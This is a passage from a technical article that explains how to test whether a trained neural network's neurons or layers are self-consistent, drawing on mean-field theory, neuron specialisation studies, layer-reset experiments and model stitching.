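where the subscripts mark two neurons picked independently from the same cloud. $D$ is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that every original neuron sits at 0 on a line, while half the test neurons sit at $-1$ and half at $1$. The averages agree, but $D^2=2-0-1=1$, so the measure picks up a difference in shape that the averages miss.

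Both distances can count equivalent neurons, such as sign-flipped ones, as different. Comparing the contributions $a\,\phi(w\cdot x)$ over a fixed set of inputs avoids this. Dmitry and Lauren point to a coarser summary in a footnote, the "data kernel", which adds up the products of each neuron's activations on pairs of inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x').$$

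The kernel is still usable when neurons have thousands of weights. But it ignores the output weights, and two different clouds can have the same kernel, so it works better alongside other measures than alone.

The distance between two finite samples is never exactly zero, even when they come from the same distribution. To estimate how much distance chance would produce, the researcher can pool the two clouds, randomly relabel the neurons many times and recalculate the distance each time. With enough neurons, though, this procedure will also flag differences too small to matter. It therefore helps to compare the result with two reference distances, one between the clouds of two original networks trained from different seeds and one between a wrong background and its test neurons. For a good match, the distance should be about the same as the first and much smaller than the second.

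### How many neurons the test needs

In the comments under the post, a reader asked whether the method needs a large excess of neurons, since the neurons have to map out the whole distribution. The reader also asked how it could work in networks that have little spare capacity and rely on superposition, which is another departure from the theory.

Vaintrob replied that an accurate output takes far fewer neurons than densely filling a $D$-dimensional cloud, which would seem to take a number exponential in $D$. On any one input, each neuron contributes a single number and the network adds these numbers up, so the problem is one-dimensional and the law of large numbers takes effect quickly. He claimed that if neurons can be drawn from the right distribution, $N$ of them reproduce the output to within about $\log(N)/\sqrt{N}$ on almost all inputs.

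The bound follows from standard probability if each neuron's contribution lies between $-1$ and $1$. The typical error of an average of $N$ independent contributions is at most $1/\sqrt N$, and the logarithm allows for rare larger deviations. The bound $\log(N)/\sqrt N$ is about 0.17 for 2,048 neurons and 0.014 for a million. With 2,048 neurons, the chance of exceeding it on a given input is below one in a trillion by Hoeffding's inequality. Bounding the activations alone doesn't guarantee this, because each activation is multiplied by an output weight that can be large. In their later proof, Vaintrob and Hänni cap the output weights.

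Vaintrob's claim is about the output and doesn't establish how many neurons are needed to compare clouds. The sampling error of the Wasserstein distance between $D$-dimensional clouds shrinks roughly as $M^{-1/D}$ for $M$ neurons when $D$ is greater than 2. With ten weights per neuron, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many neurons. The comparison was easy in the clover experiment because each neuron had only two input weights and one output weight. A neuron in a language model has thousands of input weights, so a researcher could verify the recombined function with far fewer neurons than it would take to show that the clouds match.

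The bound also doesn't show whether the background is self-consistent. It limits the difference between the function that 2,048 test neurons produce and the one that infinitely many would produce. If the background is wrong, the test neurons' function still converges just as quickly as their number grows, but to a function that differs from the background.

In the comments, Vaintrob described the hard part as proving that a well-behaved distribution of neurons exists at all, a problem he and Hänni took up in their paper. They consider networks of fixed depth whose inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, and tasks that an infinitely wide network can learn from an amount of data polynomial in the number of inputs. For such tasks, they prove that a network of polynomial width can match the infinitely wide one to within any chosen error, on every input at once. This goes beyond a routine sampling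 result because training shapes the distribution, and the influence of the data could in principle have been spread thinly over a huge number of weak directions.

Their proof rules this out by splitting each hidden layer's behaviour into a few "active" directions and many "lazy" ones. The active directions carry most of what the network has learned from the data, and the lazy ones can be redrawn from the starting distribution with almost no effect on the output. This suggests comparing clouds in deeper networks by measuring distance only along the active directions. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds the distribution they analyse or that their bounds are small enough to be practical, and Vaintrob notes that the bounds grow very quickly with depth.

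### Wrong backgrounds and repeated seeds

Interpretability methods have a record of finding structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analyses of the time, the study found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and quantifying the uncertainty.

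The wrong background in the clover experiment is an alternative of this kind, but it is far from the original network. It is near the Gaussian process regime, so its cloud has a different shape, and it may also fit the target better or worse. That difference in residual alone could keep the test neurons from aligning. A better control would be a network with nearly the same loss but a different cloud.

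Running the test with slightly wrong backgrounds would show how sensitive it is. The simplest way to make such a background is to multiply the frozen output by a constant. In the linear example, a background that is 5% too large leaves the test neurons with only small weights, so a pass would be strong evidence that the background is right to within a few percent. On another task, a 5% change might hardly affect the test neurons, and a pass would be much weaker evidence. A network saved halfway through training would be a useful intermediate case.

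Repeating the experiment with different seeds matters because all 2,048 test neurons trained against the same frozen network. They show precisely how neurons respond to that network, but they are not independent confirmations of the theory. For a claim about networks trained on the task in general, the sample size is the number of original networks, which appears to be one in the published experiment. The original training and the test both take little compute at this scale, so a researcher could repeat the whole procedure for dozens of seeds and report the spread of distances.

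### Repeating the loop

Dmitry and Lauren went round the loop once, from a background to its test neurons and from those to a new network. A researcher could continue by freezing the new network, training fresh test neurons against it, and so on. As the linear example showed, this can fail even when the original background is self-consistent, because the test neurons overreact to small errors. The remedy is to mix in only a small fraction $\eta$ of the new output at each round:

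$$f_{\text{next}}=(1-\eta)\,f_{\text{background}}+\eta\,f_{\text{test}}.$$

In that example, the loop converges only if $\eta$ is below about 0.011. Above that, each round overshoots by more than the error it corrects.

With small steps, the loop can also be used to look for other solutions. Dmitry and Lauren note that the self-consistency equation has a unique solution in many cases of interest, but Vaintrob and Hänni allow that an infinitely wide network could be a mixture of several self-consistent states. Starting the loop from different backgrounds could show whether the clover is the only self-consistent cloud for its task.

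## When do trained networks depart from the single-neuron theory?

Most of the evidence on the single-neuron theory comes from training whole networks. Researchers calculate the distribution that mean-field theory predicts for one neuron, train complete networks on the same task, and compare the results with the prediction. None of the studies in this section freezes a trained network and retrains its neurons one at a time, so they check only the theory behind the self-consistency test.

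The theory predicts fairly well when neurons begin to learn something recognisable. It is less accurate once neurons specialise and a few of them account for most of the network's output.

### Two kinds of neuron on a cubic task

The researchers behind *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* used a target that depends on only one direction in a 150-dimensional input space. If $z$ is the input's component along that direction, the target is

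$$y = z - 0.3\,(z^3 - 3z).$$

The network has 700 neurons with a bounded, S-shaped activation and learns from 3,000 examples. Training uses noise and weight decay and continues until the weights settle into their long-run distribution.

Their self-consistency loop is the one described earlier, except that it averages over the output weights and calculates the network's average output by regression with the data kernel.

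On this task the residual contains only two unknown numbers, because it has the form $b\,z + c\,(z^3-3z)$. Each neuron has 150 input weights, but only their component $q$ along the target direction departs from the bell curve that weight decay produces. With the researchers' settings, and up to a constant,

$$-\ln p(q) = d\left[q^2 - \frac{u}{\pi}\,\frac{q^2}{1+q^2}\left(b - c\,\frac{q^2}{1+q^2}\right)^2\right], \qquad u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N}.$$

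Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $N$ the number of neurons, $n$ the number of examples and $\sigma^2$ the noise level. Weight decay alone would give the output weights a variance of $\sigma_a^2/N$.

The $q^2$ term comes from weight decay and favours small weights. The other term lowers the expression for neurons that reduce the error, and $u$ sets the size of this effect. When $u$ is small, the expression has a single minimum at $q=0$. Before the network learns the cubic part of the target, $c$ is about $-0.3$, so the last bracket grows with $q$. A neuron strongly aligned with the target direction has a response curved enough to help fit the cubic part as well as the linear one. This creates two more minima near $q=\pm1$, which become as deep as the one at $q=0$ when $u\approx30.2$.

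The theory has three phases:

- **Gaussian feature learning.** All neurons follow a bell curve around zero, although the curve can stretch along the target direction.
- **Mixed phase.** Some neurons stay around zero while others cluster near $q=\pm1$.
- **Fully aligned phase.** Almost all neurons belong to the outer clusters.

The mixed phase persists over a range of settings because of feedback between the neurons and the background. Neurons that move to the outer clusters reduce the residual, which makes the outer valleys shallower. The share of neurons there settles where all the valleys are about equally deep. The researchers compare this to water vapour under compression, where each new droplet relieves some of the pressure that made it form.

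To check the predictions, they trained 200 networks on 50 datasets, which gave 140,000 neurons at a width of 700. They repeated the experiment with smaller and larger networks. Before the transition, the measured distribution of $q$ moved closer to the predicted curve as the networks grew, even for rare values of $q$. By the formula above, $u=30.2$ corresponds to a noise level of about 0.18, and the trained networks began to learn the cubic part at about that level. The match was worse close to the transition, which the researchers attribute to the networks' limited size. Their derivation covers the approach to the transition and a short stretch after it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the theory's accuracy later on.

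A second experiment used only 600 examples and a larger cubic part. At a width of 2,800, the neurons stayed in one group. When the researchers narrowed the network to 1,400 and then 700 neurons, the outer clusters appeared, as expected from the formula, in which $u$ is inversely proportional to $N$. At 700 neurons, the error on new examples also fell sharply late in training, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

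A self-consistency test can work with clusters like these, as the multiplication example showed, but a cluster becomes a problem when it contains only a few neurons.

### The predicted weights for modular addition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* also derives a weight distribution for addition modulo 401. Here the researchers solved the equations numerically and did not train networks to compare with the result. The model has 1,000 neurons that square their inputs, and its training data are the complete addition table.

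A neuron has one weight for each possible value of the first number and one for each value of the second. The researchers break both sets of weights into waves. Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the sizes of the wave with frequency $k$ in the two sets, and let $a$ be the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned. Each frequency then contributes

$$P\left[\tfrac12\left(A_k^2+B_k^2\right) - u\,a^2A_k^2B_k^2\right]$$

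to the negative logarithm of the probability, where $P=401$ and $u$ again measures the strength of the data relative to the noise. A neuron gains only if it has the same frequency in both sets of weights. For small waves the product $A_k^2B_k^2$ is negligible, so small waves shrink back to zero, while sufficiently large ones can sustain themselves. That is why the transition is abrupt.

This expression would fall without limit for very large waves, so the researchers added a weight-decay term that grows with the sixth power of the wave's size. They chose its exact form partly because it keeps the frequencies independent of one another. The mixed phase begins when the noise level falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the unlearned fraction drops from 1 to 0.7.

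The only experimental support is a comparison with earlier work by Andrey Gromov, who found cosine-shaped weights in trained networks of this type. The predicted neurons have the same shape, and each wave can start at any point. The comparison supports the predicted kind of neuron but doesn't test the predicted proportions.

Because 401 is prime, the calculation treats every nonzero frequency alike. A very wide network should therefore use all of them equally often, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on five. The two are not directly comparable, since the transformer was trained with cross-entropy, a loss that mainly requires the correct answer to score highest. With squared error, each missing frequency leaves its own error. The formula implies that test neurons trained against a network with missing frequencies would favour those frequencies and so fail to reproduce the original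 neurons.

### Nine neurons out of 512

Göring and colleagues found a clearer departure from the theory. Their task, sparse parity, has 35 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of the first four. They trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons, using noise and weight decay, for up to 7.5 million steps.

With too few examples, the networks learned nothing useful. Past a critical number, their output abruptly began to correlate with the target. Mean-field theory predicts this transition at roughly the right number of examples, while a theory that keeps the input weights at their initial bell curve predicts only smooth, slow improvement. But after the transition, the trained networks' error fell much faster than mean-field theory predicted.

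The weights explain the departure from the single-neuron theory. In a trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target, and those nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the rest. The weights of most other neurons stayed close to their starting distribution.

Göring and colleagues explain this as competition between neurons. All neurons train on the same residual, but some by chance start out better aligned with the relevant inputs. These neurons receive larger updates, which improve their alignment and make later updates larger still. As they fit the target, the shared residual shrinks, and weight decay comes to dominate the updates to the less aligned neurons. The researchers propose this as a hypothesis about training, supported by the lopsided weights they found at the end.

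Plain mean-field theory cannot describe such a race because it gives every neuron the same average residual and draws all neurons from one distribution. As a result, the weights it predicts on the relevant inputs are much less extreme than those in the trained networks.

### A correction that fits the networks but not the test

To repair the theory, Göring and colleagues gave each input its own strength of weight decay. Input $j$ adds $\tfrac12\rho_jw_j^2$ to a neuron's energy, and the theory determines $\rho_j$ from the weights themselves:

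$$\rho_j=\frac{\alpha_0+N/2}{\alpha_0/d+(N/2)\,\langle w_j^2\rangle}.$$

The angle brackets denote an average over neurons, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant that hardly matters at this width. If the average squared weight on an input rises tenfold, the penalty on that input's weights falls almost tenfold, so they can grow further. Irrelevant inputs keep a strong penalty. This produces the same kind of self-reinforcing selection as the race between neurons, without modelling how individual neurons interact.

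The researchers compared both versions of the theory with trained networks at 70 combinations of noise level and number of examples. The plain theory blurred and shifted the boundary between failure and success. The corrected theory largely reproduced the boundary's true position and sharpness, including a range in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. Like the trained networks, it also produced a few strongly specialised neurons.

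They also proved that, with unlimited data and a slight initial advantage for the relevant inputs, the correction changes how the transition depends on the number of irrelevant inputs. The highest noise level at which learning can start falls as $1/\sqrt d$ in the plain theory, where $d$ is the total number of inputs, but does not depend on $d$ in the corrected theory.

However, the better fit does not fix the single-neuron test. The real networks were trained with the same weight decay on every input. A test neuron trained on the same objective would therefore follow the plain single-neuron distribution for its frozen background rather than the corrected one. A researcher could give the test neuron the adjusted penalties, but would first have to estimate them from the trained network. The penalties, as well as the residual, would then give the test neuron information about which inputs matter,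 so a match would be weaker evidence.

Göring and colleagues solve their equations with a method a little like a repeated self-consistency test. They train 512 simulated neurons from random weights against a residual that they recalculate every few steps. But the residual comes from the simulated neurons themselves, so the calculation finds a solution of the theory and doesn't test an existing network.

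### Why a specialised neuron breaks the test

The single-neuron test assumes that removing one neuron leaves the residual practically unchanged. Suppose a network produces 0.9 of the target, with some number of neurons contributing equally. Removing one of them changes the residual as follows.

| Neurons sharing the function | Residual with all present | Residual with one removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 0.102 |
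| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The middle column is the signal a test neuron trains on in Dmitry and Lauren's version, which leaves the original network complete. The right-hand column is the error that the rest of the network leaves for an original neuron to reduce. With 512 neurons, the two are nearly equal. With nine, the test neuron gets only half the signal that an original neuron gets, and with one, it gets a tenth. The test neuron may therefore stay small even if training would reliably produce a specialised neuron to replace one that was removed.

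Removing a neuron first solves only part of the problem, because the result depends on which neuron the researcher removes. Removing one of the nine leaves a large gap that a test neuron might well specialise to fill, while removing any of the other 503 leaves almost no gap. These are different training problems with different single-neuron distributions, so it would make little sense to pool their results and compare them with the whole network.

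Recombining independently trained neurons can also produce too much or too little output, because the number that specialise varies by chance. If each of 512 new neurons had an independent 9-in-512 chance of specialising, typically 6 to 12 would do so, and the new network would produce between two-thirds and four-thirds of the original output. Neurons that train together avoid this because, once nine of them fit the target, little error remains to make a tenth grow.

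Comparing clouds could also give a false pass. Nine neurons are less than 2% of 512, so a test that reproduced the other 503 and missed all nine would give a very similar plot, even though the recombined network would have lost the function. Researchers can guard against this by measuring how much each original neuron contributes to the output before they run the test. When Göring and colleagues did this for sparse parity, the contributions were all close to zero with 100 examples, but with 1,000 a few were far larger than the rest.

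### Does a wider network solve the problem?

Whether extra width helps depends on the activation function and on how the output scales with width. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate the number of specialised neurons by looking for the most probable arrangement of weights that could produce the target. They count a neuron as specialised if its response centres on a non-zero multiple of one particular feature.

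Take a two-layer network with bounded activations, a cubic target and $M$ specialised neurons. Aligning one neuron with a single direction out of $d$ costs about $d$, because weight decay makes such alignment unlikely. The neurons also need large enough output weights to produce the target, which costs about $N/M$ when the output scale is $1/\sqrt N$. The total is

$$dM+\frac NM,$$

and it is lowest at $M=\sqrt{N/d}$. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles the number of specialised neurons but halves their share of the network. To check this, Rubin and colleagues trained 300 networks with 40 inputs and counted neurons whose alignment exceeded three standard deviations of the bell curve. The count grew in proportion to $\sqrt{N/d}$, as predicted.

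With an output scale of $1/N$, the second penalty becomes $N^2/M$ and the best number of specialised neurons becomes $N/\sqrt d$. As the network widens, these neurons remain a constant share of it and each contributes less. This setting suits the single-neuron test much better. The relative sampling error from drawing $M$ specialised neurons is about $1/\sqrt M$, so halving it takes four times the width under this scaling, compared with sixteen times under the other.

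For unbounded activations, extra width may not help at all. In ReLU networks that learned the parity of two inputs, Rubin and colleagues found about one specialised neuron for a relevant direction. As they widened the network, that neuron grew in proportion to $(N/d)^{1/4}$, and other neurons did not take over part of its role. Their cost estimate does not favour one large neuron over several smaller ones, so the evidence for a single neuron comes from the experiment. This result shows why Vaintrob's assumption of bounded activations is important, and why the clover experiment may not carry over to ReLU networks.

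In a network with two hidden layers, the width of one layer can affect specialisation in the other. Rubin and colleagues widened the first hidden layer while keeping the second at ten neurons. At first, more first-layer neurons specialised, but beyond a certain width, second-layer neurons began to specialise on the same linear feature and the first layer moved back towards its starting distribution. A single-neuron test on the first layer could therefore give different results in two networks that differ only in width.

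Attention heads may be harder still for the theory. For a simplified attention layer, the same kind of estimate favours solutions in which a small, fixed number of heads specialise when the layer has fewer than about $\sqrt{Ld^3}$ heads, where $L$ is the length of the input sequence and $d$ is the number of values at each position. With more heads, it favours solutions in which every head stays close to its starting distribution. The experiments used two heads, far below the limit, so the estimate favours specialised heads, which are more like the nine neurons above than the other 503.

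Some parts of the theory hold in narrow networks. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, study two-layer networks trained with squared error and weight decay but no noise. They derive a condition for the best possible solution, which is that every neuron minimises the same single-neuron energy, and apply it to ReLU networks of finite width. The energy depends on the other neurons only through their combined kernel. The condition determines which neurons can occur in the best solution, but not the probability that a newly trained neuron would become one of them. It also doesn't determine the sizes of individual ReLU neurons, because a neuron with zero energy still has zero energy if its weights are doubled.

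Vaintrob accepts that specialisation limits the theory. He points out that a circuit in a narrow network may depend on one neuron or a small group with no spare copies, and that researchers have found such neurons in image-recognition networks. He expects these cases to need a separate analysis and doubts that mean-field theory alone can explain real networks.

### Depth and shared neurons

The test is harder to set up in deeper networks because the residual alone no longer defines a test neuron's training problem. Later layers mix the neuron's contribution with those of other neurons, so the researcher has to train the neuron, including its outgoing weights to every neuron in the next layer, through those frozen layers.

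In Vaintrob's informal picture of a deep, very wide network, each neuron has a job. The weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is random, with a distribution that depends only on their two jobs. If the network computes a logical formula, for instance, there might be one job for each step. The number of jobs depends on the task and data, not on the width, and it can be large. For a single-neuron test to work, each job would need many neurons, so a network with thousands of neurons could still be too narrow if it had thousands of jobs.

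Vaintrob thinks the bounds in his proof with Hänni may be practical for networks with two or three layers, but not more. He expects that a further condition, which limits how strongly a network can react to small changes in its input, would remove the bounds' severe dependence on depth, but he and Hänni have not yet proved this.

In superposition, many functions share the same neurons. Even if mean-field theory described each function perfectly on its own, adding those descriptions together would not describe the combined network, because the functions compete for limited resources, above all the total size of the weights. Rubin and colleagues list interactions between several features, including superposition, among the questions their method leaves open.

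Vaintrob answers that this competition might help. Because parallel circuits share a limited amount of weight, each one is under stronger effective weight decay than it would be alone. Under the $1/\sqrt N$ scaling, a single simple task would leave the neurons of a very wide network close to their starting distribution, but many circuits together might each behave as if the network used the more favourable $1/N$ scaling. He says this can be worked out fully for one model, which removes noise from sparse signals. For language models it remains a conjecture, and he calls the overall picture a cartoon.

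If the conjecture is right, it affects which data a researcher should use for a test. A neuron retrained only on examples that use one circuit would no longer have to divide its weights among several functions, so it would lose the extra regularisation. It could then settle on a different solution even if the frozen background were self-consistent on the full data.

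## What happens when a whole layer is redrawn or retrained?

By 2014, more than a decade before Dmitry and Lauren proposed the single-neuron test, researchers were freezing part of a trained network and retraining the rest. They worked with networks that classify real photographs, so their results reveal problems that a toy experiment can miss. Most measured only accuracy and did not check whether retraining recovered the original weights or activations.

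### Why a layer is not just a large neuron

One neuron in a wide network barely affects the rest, but in a plain deep network every signal passes through every layer. A new layer therefore has to train inside the network, with the error backpropagated through the frozen layers above it.

The frozen layers are still fitted to the original layer. Suppose unit 7 of that layer responded to whiskers, and the next layer connects unit 7 to the output for "cat". If the whole network were retrained, any unit could take over that role, but with the next layer frozen, the whisker signal has to come from unit 7 at its original strength. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones normally leaves the network's output unchanged, but here the outgoing weights cannot adjust. A researcher can therefore compare the old and new layers unit by unit, without first searching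 for the best matching between them.

The frozen neighbouring layers still leave much of the retrained layer undetermined. Suppose a layer of 512 linear units feeds ten outputs through a frozen matrix $V$. If $h$ is the layer's input and $W$ its weights, the network computes $VWh$. The layer's activations can vary in 512 independent directions, but at most ten of these affect the output. Without weight decay, gradient descent never changes $W$ in the remaining directions, so $W$ keeps its random starting values there. Two retrained layers could therefore have almost entirely different weights even though the network computes exactly the same function with either one.

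Weight decay removes this freedom by shrinking any part of the weights that does not affect the output. With squared error, the linear layer then has a single best response, meaning the weights that minimise the training objective while everything else stays fixed. If the original layer had converged under the same objective, it was already at that minimum, so retraining must restore its exact weights, even if changing $V$ and $W$ together would produce a better network. Retraining a nonlinear layer may not restore the original weights, because the layer can have many equally good best responses and training can stop at a poor solution.

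### Resetting a layer without retraining it

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer measured how much networks depend on the weights of individual layers by resetting or redrawing one layer at a time, without retraining it.

One of their networks had three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and classified handwritten digits. Redrawing any layer's weights at random reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its starting weights also did serious damage, but the later layers could be reset with little loss. Since the later layers worked with their original random weights but not with new ones, the rest of the network had adapted to those particular weights.

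If a researcher resets a layer to its original starting weights during a self-consistency test, the network may perform well before any retraining, and its recovery would then be almost no evidence of self-consistency. Drawing new random weights for the layer makes the test harder and more informative.

Zhang and colleagues found that the later layers were easier to reset in wider networks and harder to reset when the task was more difficult. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict how much the network depended on them.

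Results were different for ResNets, image networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Signals can bypass a block, so many blocks tolerated even fresh random weights. The sensitive blocks were spread through the network rather than concentrated near the input. The table gives percentage error rates on two image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes).

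| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset, average | Blocks left untrained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

All these figures exclude the first block of each network stage. For the last two columns, the researchers froze or removed all the other blocks together and trained what remained.

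In ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, resetting a block adds only 0.2 percentage points of error on average. A retrained block could hardly fail to recover the original accuracy, so recovering it would not be evidence of self-consistency. Researchers should measure accuracy both just after the reset and after retraining, to see how much accuracy there was to recover.

Some layers can each be reset alone with little effect on performance. When Zhang and colleagues reset all of these layers at once, performance usually suffered badly, although they could reset about half if they chose carefully.

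### Module criticality

*The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2019) replaced the coarse labels "ambient" and "critical" with a continuous measure. In that paper, a module is a single linear operation, such as one convolution, so the measure applies to smaller parts than the ResNet blocks above.

Let $\theta_i^0$ be a module's starting weights and $\theta_i^F$ its trained weights. The researchers move the module along the straight line between them,

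$$\theta_i^\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0+\alpha\,\theta_i^F,$$

and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, while every other module keeps its trained weights. The module's criticality is the smallest value of

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit, with $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ both between 0 and 1. A module scores low if it can go most of the way back to its starting weights and tolerates a lot of noise there.

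For example, suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. One still works at $\alpha=0.1$ with noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of 100. The other needs $\alpha=0.9$ and works only with noise of 0.01 or less, which gives 810,000.

In ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, one convolution in the second stage was clearly critical, while resetting most modules to their starting weights had little effect. Chatterji and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed the initialisation or the optimiser. They also found that the sum of criticality over all modules ranked architectures by their performance on new data better than earlier measures did.

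Criticality could help a researcher interpret a retrained layer. The wider the valley of low error around the original layer, the more a new layer's weights can differ from the original ones and still reach the original loss. But criticality covers only the region around one line in weight space, and a layer that starts from fresh random weights may end up in a different valley.

### When the upper layers cannot find their way back

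In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer image network on 500 ImageNet classes, froze its first $n$ layers, reset the remaining layers to new random weights, and retrained those layers on the same images. They used this mainly as a control for experiments on transferring layers to new tasks, but it is also a self-consistency test in which the upper layers are the component and accuracy is the score.

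The original network classified 62.5% of held-out images correctly. The retrained network did just as well with one or two layers frozen. It did worse with three to six frozen, though the drop was largest at four and five and small at six. With seven layers frozen, it matched the original accuracy again.

A good solution existed in every case, because the original upper layers had reached 62.5% on top of the same frozen layers. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that training had failed to find it again. They attributed this to co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers develop together and come to depend on details of each other's features. Freezing one side prevents the gradual mutual adjustment that produced the original solution. The drop disappeared when the researchers also trained the lower layers.

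The way the effect depends on where the network is cut is consistent with this explanation. When the cut is near the input, most of the co-adapted layers are retrained together and can adapt to each other again. Cuts in the middle separate layers that depend on each other and leave the layers above hard to train. Near the output, there is little to relearn. With seven layers frozen, only the output layer is new, and its training objective has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

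Accuracy on held-out images cannot fully establish the explanation, because the retrained layers might have fitted the training images equally well but generalised worse. Comparing training losses would help distinguish the two possibilities. Either way, a component can fail to return to its original solution even when the rest of the network is frozen exactly as it was. After a failed test, the researcher should therefore restart the component near its original weights. If it stays there, the original solution is at least stable, and retraining probably just failed to find it.

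Accuracy can also recover substantially when the rest of the network is untrained. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, left almost all of a network at its random starting weights and trained only one block and the parameters that rescale each unit's signal. After ten passes through the data, training the best block gave about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in each of two architectures, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best results were 33%, from training only the output layer, and 32%, from training a block in the middle of the network.

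These networks performed well below fully trained ones, but the component had learned much of the task without learned weights in the other blocks. An untrained background is therefore a useful control for any layer test. Only accuracy above this control's can count as evidence that the trained background helped to restore the component.

### Freezing the layer and retraining everything else

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for removing one participant's data from a network that several participants trained together. The method multiplies one layer's weights by $-1$, which disrupts the network. It then trains the whole network further on the data that should remain, whereas the usual tests retrain only part of the network and keep the rest fixed.

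They argue that recovery is quick because the negated layer is still useful. They formalise this by calling a network layer-wise optimal if a researcher can freeze any one layer, randomise all the others, and still reach "an acceptable optimum" by training. Layer-wise optimality concerns whether a good background can form around a component, while the usual self-consistency test is used to check whether the background can restore the component.

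For the direct test, Khalil and colleagues negated and froze the first layer, then trained every other layer from new random weights. They compared the result with a network trained entirely from scratch. They used a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In the transformer, the frozen part was the convolution that turns image patches into vectors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

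| Network and data | Trained from scratch | Negated first layer frozen, others retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 82.32 | 82.32 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 54.28 | 54.53 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.73 | 86.72 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.66 | 60.30 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 48.02 | 48.10 |

Freezing the layer reduced performance by at most about one percentage point, and in four of the five cases training took less computation than starting from scratch.

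Negation is a milder change than it seems because the next layer can sometimes cancel it by reversing the signs of its own weights, as with the sign-flipped neurons described earlier. Khalil and colleagues prove a version of this for several kinds of activation function. Their proof does not cover ReLU, but they conjecture that the property holds approximately for it.

The experiment tested only the first layer, although the definition applies to every layer. Khalil and colleagues regard the property as obvious for the layers they did not negate, because those come from a network that was already optimal. That guarantees a good set of partners exists for each layer, but Yosinski and colleagues' results suggest that training may not find it. Success is also easiest in the first layer. In the 2014 experiments, the first two layers worked almost perfectly even under upper layers trained on a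 different set of 500 classes, because the early layers of image networks tend to learn similar detectors for edges and patches of colour.

Another reason a pass in this reversed test is weak evidence about the original network is that the retrained layers can learn a new solution around the frozen layer, which may not have kept its old role. A frozen random first layer would be a useful comparison. It noticeably reduced accuracy in Yosinski and colleagues' network, but the drop may be smaller in other architectures.

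### Joining two frozen halves

Model stitching comes closer to retraining a single layer. As *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) sets out, the researcher takes the lower part of one trained network, called the source or sender, and the upper part of another, called the receiver. Both stay frozen. A small new layer between them, the stitch, learns to convert the sender's activations into something the receiver can use. The combined network is

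$$h(x)=g_{\text{upper}}\big(T(f_{\text{lower}}(x))\big),$$

where only $T$ is trained. Researchers usually restrict $T$ to an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver did on its own, they count the two networks as functionally similar at that point.

If both halves come from the same network, stitching closely resembles a self-consistency test on a layer. In both, the researcher trains a new layer between frozen neighbours and checks whether performance returns. The main difference is that stitching adds a layer instead of replacing one the network learned. Because the methods are so alike, stitching's failures as a measure of similarity are a reason to be cautious about layer tests too.

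*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) reported an early sign of trouble. In small ResNets, a stitch could connect a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver and still give high accuracy, even though activations at such different depths should represent quite different stages of processing. The researchers suggested that the stitch produced activations that differed from those the receiver normally gets but led to similar answers.

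### Successful stitches between unrelated networks

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks whose sources of information they could control. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, then trained one network to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to recognise the colour while the digit varied. They joined the lower part of the colour network to the upper part of the digit network and trained the stitch between them on images in which colour and digit always agreed. At every layer where they tried joining the networks, the combination was more accurate on these images than the digit network alone.

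The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured images, with no digits or other shapes, and joined it to a receiver that had learned greyscale digits. They also trained and tested the stitch on plain colours. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with the receiver's usual 99% on digits, even though the receiver had never learned anything about colour.

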